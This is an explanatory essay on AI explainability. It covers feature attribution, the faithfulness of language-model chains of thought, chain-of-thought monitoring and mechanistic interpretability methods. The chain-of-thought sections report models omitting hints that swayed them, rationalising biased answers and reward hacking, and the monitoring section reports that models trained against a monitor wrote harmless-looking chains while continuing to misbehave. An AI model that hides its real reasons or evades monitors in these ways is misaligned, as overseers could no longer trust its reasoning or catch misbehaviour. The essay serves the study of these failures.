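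Bordt and colleagues hold that nobody can prove such a choice wrong, because a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" to compare the explanation with. This is too strong, because the lender's formula does contain a definite fact, that the two problems together add 40 points beyond what they add separately. There is just no uniquely correct way to divide those 40 points between the two inputs. The argument succeeds against methods that must make such a division, but it does not show that there is nothing to discover about how a model works.

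Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner appointed to check the bank's explanations could not tell whether they had anything to do with the model unless she could run it. If she could, they say, she would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing error rates between groups on data she chose herself. Even full access to the code would not tell her which of several reasonable explanations the bank should have given.

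A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing a method, settings and reference data in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults are sometimes possible, but see no principled way to settle every choice, and the bank would still choose its model. Their argument is also weaker for the applicant than for the examiner, because the applicant can't run the model herself and a true statement about her debt may be the only useful information she can get. Someone else would have to ensure that the bank gives her a true counterfactual that she can also act on.

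### What these methods can show

A SHAP value of 30 for debt correctly describes the lender's formula, provided the reader knows the reference applicant and that the value is an average over two orders. If the model is a weighted sum, the reader can also use such values to work out what changing an input would do. For other models, the values are better used as clues about where to look. Bordt and colleagues agree that these methods can point to some of the factors behind a decision, which makes them useful for finding errors and for scientific research.

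Comparing methods can make feature scores more reliable clues to a model's behaviour. *XALIGN* (2026) applies LIME and two versions of SHAP to credit and weather data, and treats agreement as practical evidence that a result is not a quirk of one technique, but not as proof that a relationship is correct or causal. Disagreement may indicate that features interact or that the model had little data on similar cases, so an analyst should investigate before acting on the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features.

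If an explanation gives postcodes high values in a lender's model, an engineer can change only the postcodes in a sample of files and rerun the model. If the model's outputs change, she has established that it uses postcodes. This is a small gain in transparency on the mechanistic account, although she still won't know which parts of the network process the postcodes, or whether people in those areas repay less often. If the explanation gives postcodes values near 0, she needs to run the same test before she can say that the model ignores them.

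## Tests of the reasons language models give in words

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences rather than with a score for each input. The explanation often comes before the answer, as written intermediate reasoning called a chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application. For the refused applicant, the model writes that she has missed a payment and has high debt, that people with both problems often fail to repay, and that the lender should therefore refuse her. These reasons seem to make the model transparent on the human-centred account, because she can read them and they concern her own case. They also seem to make it transparent on the mechanistic account, because the model wrote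 them before its answer. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. The statement about her debt could therefore have helped cause the refusal, unlike a SHAP value, which is calculated after the decision.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how writing out intermediate steps helps language models. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for further steps. Researchers have found components in transformers that pick out the latest result in the text.

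A model's chain of thought need not describe the computation that produces its answer. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which models solved hard problems after producing only strings of dots, which allowed more computation but gave readers no information about the reasoning. Other studies found that a model may work on a problem by several routes at once, and its chain of thought may describe only one of them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a chain of thought is faithful to the computation.

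### Whether the answer depends on the chain

If a chain of thought causes an answer, changing the chain should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off at successive points, one after every sentence, and had the model answer immediately. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the chain and let the model continue from there.

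In one of their questions, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its chain of reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and answered 4.67 per cent. The question still contained the right figure, so the model was evidently relying on the chain.

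The model relied on its chains of thought much more for some tasks than for others. On algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Without a chain, the model could answer 96 per cent of the easiest science questions but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems. Larger models may likewise rely less on a chain because they can answer more questions without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

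The test does not fully support this conclusion, because a model that could answer without the chain may still describe its reasoning correctly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, point out that networks often have several routes to the same result. To find the square root of 144, a model might remember that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the answer, so deleting one step would change nothing. They also warn that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the odd text rather than the loss of an important step.

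Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a chain of thought might help the model in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the chain with dots gave no better accuracy than having no chain, so extra computation alone did not explain why the chain helped this model. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence that the model was not storing useful information in its wording.

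Even a chain that determines the answer can mislead. Suppose the lending model writes that the applicant's income is too low, and deleting that sentence would change its decision to refuse her. The decision then depends on the chain, but the model may have written the sentence because of something the chain leaves out, such as a note in her file from a loan officer who wants to refuse her.

### Whether the chain mentions a known cause

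Researchers test for such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. Their chains of thought did not mention the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

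Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Barez and colleagues report that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. He asked 498 questions, some of them graduate-level science, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its number of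 parameters, so the decline with size that Lanham and colleagues found may not be general.

The 89.9 per cent is encouraging, but it applies to the full reasoning, which not every user sees. When Young searched for keywords, he found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. Final answers may simply be shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the loan officer's note.

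These rates also vary with the test and the method of scoring. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39 per cent of the time in Chen and colleagues' study and 59 per cent in another that Barez and colleagues cite. Young reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which it mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying his own 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than treating any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

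### Unfaithful chains without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and models might do better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of factual questions. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the things compared, such as "Did film X come out later than film Y?" and "Did film Y come out later than film X?" The correct answer was yes to one and no to the other.

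Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to a pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of reasoning looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model had a tendency to answer no and generated an argument to fit.

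Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model answered one version correctly much more often than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04 per cent, or two pairs.

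That last figure is compatible with the same model's failure to mention three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers. The hint tests count only cases in which something swayed the model, whereas most of the ordinary questions may have contained nothing to sway it. Rates like 0.04 per cent are the better guide to how often a chain misleads in everyday use, although they cover only one type of error on simple comparisons. The hint tests are more relevant when a particular influence is suspected, such as the loan officer's note.

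The contradictory answers may also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model stated inconsistent facts but kept the same line of argument, so faulty recall is hard to rule out. But for the median model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs. The researchers also found traces of the leaning in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, though they call their evidence preliminary.

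They then examined chains that led to correct answers on problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem asks for which values of n an equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as illogical. The chain is unfaithful because it claims a careful examination but shows no sign of one. The shortcut alone would not make it unfaithful, since an illogical step may accurately record illogical reasoning. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

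Two papers from August 2026 also test chains without planted hints. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) changes the input factors that a chain calls decisive and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. For example, if the lending model wrote that the applicant's debt was decisive, the lender would run her application again with low debt. If the model still refused her, the chain would be wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds chains that contain no false reason but omit something important, so a reader could not use them to predict what the model would do.

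### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues argue from this kind of evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone has verified it. For them, a chain is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It does not have to report every calculation. They break this down into four conditions:

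- Causal relevance. Each step makes a difference. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced "her debt is high" with "her debt is low", that step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence. The answer results from the stated reasoning. If the model refused the applicant because of the loan officer's note and then made a case against her, this condition fails even if every sentence in the case is true.
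- Completeness. The chain discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness. The reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

The fourth condition does not belong with the others. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strictly required, because a model may reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model refuses people because of a fallacy, a chain of thought that reproduces the fallacy is faithful, and it is especially useful to anyone looking for faults.

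Cutting or corrupting a chain tests relevance and dependence, while planting a hint mainly tests completeness, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Barez and colleagues add that even when a model mentions hints often, the other steps in its chain may have had no effect.

Barez and colleagues distinguish failures by how much a reader can still learn. A chain of thought is misleading if it gives invented reasons for an answer that the prompt hinted at. If a chain gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, the answer is right but the reader can't follow how the model reached it. A chain may also leave out a shortcut, as when a model adds 36 and 59 by one method and describes another. Barez and colleagues think chains with such omissions can still be useful if someone validates them.

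They suspect that such failures are hard to avoid, because a transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. Pan and colleagues give the same explanation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for it comes from small models.

They checked how often researchers overlook the problem in 1,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, whose abstracts mention chain of thought. GPT-4o used excerpts from each paper to sort them into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on visible reasoning for safety. It placed 217 papers in the top two levels, where a central method or safety argument would fail if the chains were unfaithful.

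The true number could be much lower. As one check, the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. In 10 cases, GPT-4o classified the paper as relying on faithful chains and the human reader disagreed, usually because the paper used chains in its method but made no claim about interpretability. If GPT-4o flagged papers in this sample at the same rate as in the whole set, it flagged about 22, and nearly half of those were mistakes. The counts for high-stakes fields are more reliable because the researchers checked them further, but they are small: 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 on law and finance.

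### The reply that omission is not unfaithfulness

Barez and colleagues circulated a first version of their paper in 2025. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that any account of a large computation in a few sentences has to leave things out, so a chain of thought may describe part of the reasoning correctly without mentioning the hint.

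Researchers ran hint tests on three small models, presenting the hint as the opinion of a Stanford professor, as metadata, or as black squares beside the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of these chains entirely with dots, which changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also used a method from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), which alters a model's parameters to remove the content of one step, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer without a chain. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

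These results show that a chain can influence an answer, or contain information the model uses, without mentioning the hint. But they do not help a reader recognise the important steps. The unlearning paper found that the steps that most affected the model's answers did not seem plausible to people.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. They reasoned that a model that omits the hint only for brevity should mention it in some attempts, whereas more attempts would make no difference if the chains were truly unfaithful. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

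However, a user normally sees only one chain, not 16. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question and attempt, a 13 per cent chance per chain would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. For metadata and black squares, extra attempts made almost no difference in the small models. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, this suggests that those chains were unfaithful and not just brief.

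Their third experiment measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let x be the question, c the chain that the model writes for it, and c* the chain that it writes when the question includes the hint. They give the model the original question, without the hint, together with c*, and compare the probability p of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c*) − p(x, c) ]

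Suppose that the lending model, without the officer's note, refuses the applicant with probability 0.2. The lender then replaces the model's chain with one it wrote when it had the note, still leaving the note out, and the probability rises to 0.5. The note has therefore raised the probability of refusal by 0.3 through the chain, even if the chain never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava found effects above zero for the professor's opinion in all three small models, and similar results in some tests of two larger ones. They conclude that such chains are not purely after-the-fact rationalisations.

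The experiment supports that conclusion, but a chain can also conceal an influence that it transmits. If the officer's note leads the model to write that the applicant's income is too low, and this sentence then leads to the refusal, the indirect effect may be large. The chain then satisfies causal dependence but still misinforms the applicant about why she was refused the loan.

The dispute is partly about words, because Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava separate the two. They agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and they recommend combining several tests. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. It matters little to the applicant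 whether omitting the note makes the chain incomplete or unfaithful, because either way the chain left out information she needed to contest the decision.

### Reading a chain as a warning

A chain that is too incomplete to explain a decision may still give useful warnings. If the lending model writes "the officer wants a refusal, so I will find a reason", an auditor can stop the decision and investigate. But if the chain mentions only the applicant's debt, the auditor can't conclude that the note had no influence. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly say that chains are often better for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones.

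A model's chain of thought is more likely to reveal wrongdoing when the model needs the chain to carry it out. Barez and colleagues discuss the argument that some harmful actions take so much planning that a model has to write part of the plan down, where a monitor (a person or program that reads the chains) can find it. They cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which chains revealed reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). But a simple hack may need no written plan. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

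Training can also remove evidence of misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. Barez and colleagues report that when Baker and colleagues rewarded models for chains that satisfied a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave. Other researchers have tried training models to mention what influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite one such method that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent, although Zaman and Srivastava doubt how far it generalises, because the test cases closely resembled the training data.

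Researchers employed by AI developers were cautiously positive about monitoring in 2026. Three of Arcuschin's co-authors work for Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The 2026 version of their paper describes most chains as faithful and calls monitoring them a promising strategy, provided that models keep similar architectures. The condition matters because some newer designs do intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words, which would leave a monitor much less to read. Barez and colleagues, who include another Google DeepMind researcher, also recommend continuing to use chains for monitoring.

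## Experiments on the internal parts of neural networks

Researchers can examine a language model's activations to study how it reached an answer, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer while processing an input. Mechanistic interpretability studies them to seek the kind of knowledge that the mechanistic account of transparency requires.

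Single neurons are usually hard to interpret because most of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Suppose a lending network uses two neurons to represent three facts about an applicant. A missed payment gives the activation (1, 0), a short job history gives (0, 1), and high debt gives (1, 1). Each neuron responds to two facts. The three patterns, called features, have clearer meanings than the neurons.

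A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for such features. It converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then adds up the features' patterns in those strengths to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ, so that only a few features are active at once. Given the activation (1, 1), the autoencoder would activate only the high-debt feature, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. This would be wrong if the applicant actually had a missed payment and a short job history.

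Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training does not require the features to mean anything to people. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active, writes a label such as "Texas", and checks whether the label predicts where else the feature will be active. A label can pass this check but fail on other kinds of text if it describes something that only accompanies what the feature does.

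### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how they affect each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

A transformer has two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the transcoder takes the input to the MLP at each layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. So it imitates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rebuilds an activation. Like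 an autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly inactive, 30 million in this case. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model, a kind of surrogate.

Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error terms for each prompt to make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The resulting "local" replacement model matches the original on that prompt only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

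An attribution graph maps how the features in this model affect one another and the output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives the strength of the connection from one feature to another as

a = Σ f J g

Here f is what the source feature writes into the network at a given layer, J measures how that passes to the target feature's layer, and g is what the target responds to. The sum covers every layer from the source to the target. If the source writes 2 units at one layer, half reaches the target, and the target responds with 3 for each unit it receives, that layer contributes 2 × ½ × 3 = 3. The calculation holds attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt.

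The full graph is too large to read, so the multilingual study kept only the features responsible for 80 per cent of the effect on the output, and the connections responsible for 95 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues also pruned their graphs, then manually grouped the remaining features with related meanings and drew a simple diagram of the groups.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both routes at once.

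Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues altered activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

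They then gave the model the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found features for California where the Texas ones had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The text still mentioned Dallas, so this experiment shows that something inside the original model carries information about which state is meant, and that later layers use that information to choose the answer. The model named California's capital rather than another Californian city, such as Los Angeles, which suggests that the state features combine with the request for a capital, as in the graph. The experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on this route and how much on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

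The features and their labels still come from the transcoder. The label "Texas" simplifies a group of features, one of which responds to text about law and government in Texas. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas experiment the best available standard, because the original model could have given an answer that refuted the explanation. They add that the experiment reduces the dependence on the replacement model but does not remove it.

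### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the attribution graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computed the last digit exactly, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced the answer, 95.

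When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They computed a graph for the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as before.

The researchers tested the path for the last digit by intervening on a different text. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (36 + 1959). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. So the original model does use the feature to calculate a last digit, even when nobody has asked it to add. This intervention didn't test the approximate path.

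The evidence that the model used these paths is stronger than the evidence that it never carried a 1, because a pruned graph with unexplained error terms can't establish that a step is absent. But the model's account mentioned neither the estimate nor the separate calculation of the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, imitating explanations in its training data. Barez and colleagues class the account as incomplete but not false. That seems generous, because "carried the 1" describes a particular step, and the graph contains no evidence of it.

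Whether the account makes the model more transparent depends on what the reader wants it for. A pupil can use the method it describes to check that 36 + 59 = 95, but it would misinform someone who wants to know what the network did.

Attribution graphs can also help explain why a written chain of thought is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that used an invented value of 0.8 to reach 4. The graph indicated that the model had started from the hint and worked backwards to find the value it needed. A hint test can show that a chain leaves out an influence, but not how that influence produced the chain's steps.

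### Whether experiments can single out one mechanism

The two small lending networks described earlier produce matching scores for each applicant, but anyone who can set a neuron to 0 can tell them apart. A replacement model creates a harder problem because it may reproduce the original's behaviour through a different mechanism, which researchers could mistake for the original's.

*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a short study posted on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model whose real mechanism is known to show that transcoders can rewrite a process with several steps as a sum of one-step processes that give the same results. The penalty for having many active features favours this. Suppose a lender's network first detects a missed payment together with high debt, then combines this with a short job history in a later layer. A transcoder might use a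 single feature for all three problems and send its result straight to the later layer. It would predict every decision correctly, but anyone reading it would miss the intermediate step. The study also offers preliminary evidence that different types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

This bias hides intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas step, which the interventions on the original model supported. Graphs that contain only a direct route call for more caution, because they may be missing such steps. Lindsey and colleagues warn of the opposite error, where a graph contains an indirect effect that may not exist in the original model, and call this "mechanistic unfaithfulness".

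Further interventions can rule out more alternatives, since two mechanisms that produce the same outputs in normal use may respond differently when someone alters an internal state. But no finite set of tests rules out every alternative. The same mechanism may also have more than one correct description, in larger or smaller units. Lindsey and colleagues say that the notion of a feature is still "fuzzy", and expect better units to replace those of cross-layer transcoders. So these experiments can establish particular causal claims, such as that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not a unique and complete account of how the network works.

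### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they think that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The quarter is a rough estimate for one small model and depends on what the researchers found satisfying, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they can explain.

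One of the gaps arises because the graphs copy the attention patterns and treat them as fixed. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features in all three languages. Swapping in features from an English prompt changed the task from opposites to synonyms, and the model then gave a suitable synonym in each language. But the central step, from "opposite" and "small" to "large", seemed to work by changing where the model directed its attention, so the graphs couldn't show how it happened.

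The method also takes time. When it works, someone with experience can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours, but testing that picture takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety checks, because it could easily miss the part of the computation that matters. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism is therefore only modest evidence that the model is safe.

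Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Some newer methods convert activations more directly into words, so researchers do not need to label features and read graphs.

### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe and use it. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it is the matrix

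J_ℓ = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, L is the last layer, and the sum covers position t and every later position t′. The average is over a large collection of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ translates it into the form that activations have at the last layer. The model's usual final step then converts the result into a probability for each token.

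The most probable tokens indicate what the activation disposes the model to say. Representations that can be read this way are verbalisable, whether or not the model says the words. If a lending model's chain of thought mentions only the applicant's debt, but "officer" is among the lens's most probable tokens, an auditor would have reason to check the file for a note from a loan officer.

Wang and colleagues used the lens to detect unfaithful chains of thought in two openly available models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They took pairs of chains that answered the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful, and found the tokens whose representations best separated the two. They then trained a classifier to recognise how these representations changed from layer to layer and from the beginning of a chain to the end. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains,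 was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. The best other method scored 0.655 for Qwen3 and 0.644 for Llama 3.1, and guessing would score 0.5.

The classifier is wrong about one chain in four, and it needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Wang and colleagues present the results as a mechanistic explanation of how reasoning fails, but a classifier can succeed by using signs that merely accompany unfaithfulness. Showing that the patterns it detects are part of the cause would require interventions.

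### Turning activations into English

A list of likely tokens can't express much about how ideas are connected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to reconstructions that closely match the original.

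This reward does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from moving too far from the style of the summaries.

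The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many cases. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always returning the average activation. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished systems.

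In the lender's one-neuron network, for example, the neuron is 0 for three kinds of applicant and 1 for those with both a missed payment and high debt. If the four kinds are equally common, the neuron's average is 0.25, and always returning that average gives a mean squared error of 0.1875. Suppose the reconstructor correctly returns 0 for the first three kinds but only 0.5 for the last. Its mean squared error is 0.0625, so the FVE is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or about 0.67. The FVE measures how close the rebuilt numbers were to the originals, not the proportion of sentences that were true or the proportion of the network's behaviour that anyone could explain.

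To test whether the descriptions are related to what a model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break.

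When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although a similar replacement worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence of a plan, since adding the difference might just make the model more likely to produce "mouse".

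Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then edited the descriptions to say that the model would be penalised for even numbers. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The edit replaced only words about reward, so it didn't simply promote the words of the new answer. The researchers acknowledge that the model's behaviour in this test was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the service.

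### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction does not show that a description is faithful. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only has to know which activation it is. It doesn't have to know what the activation does. Suppose that the verbaliser produces these two descriptions of the lender's neuron for the refused applicant:

- "She has missed a payment and has high debt, and this adds 40 points to her risk score."
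- "She has missed a payment and has high debt, and this qualifies her for a lower interest rate."

The reconstructor could infer from the first half of either sentence that the neuron is 1. If it does not use the second half, both descriptions get the same score, even though only one is true. An intervention would distinguish the two descriptions. Holding the neuron at 0 lowers the applicant's risk score from 80 to 40, as the first description implies, and does not change her interest rate.

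In practice, the second half of a sentence may affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the verbaliser then gets credit for a closer reconstruction, not for a true description. They cite one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments, which removed claims about the input text from descriptions. Removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim. They argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims should score equally badly.

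They interpret the rhyme and reward experiments in the same way. The edited word selects a different activation, and the model's behaviour then shows that this activation matters. It remains unclear whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, because any of these could change in response to the edit.

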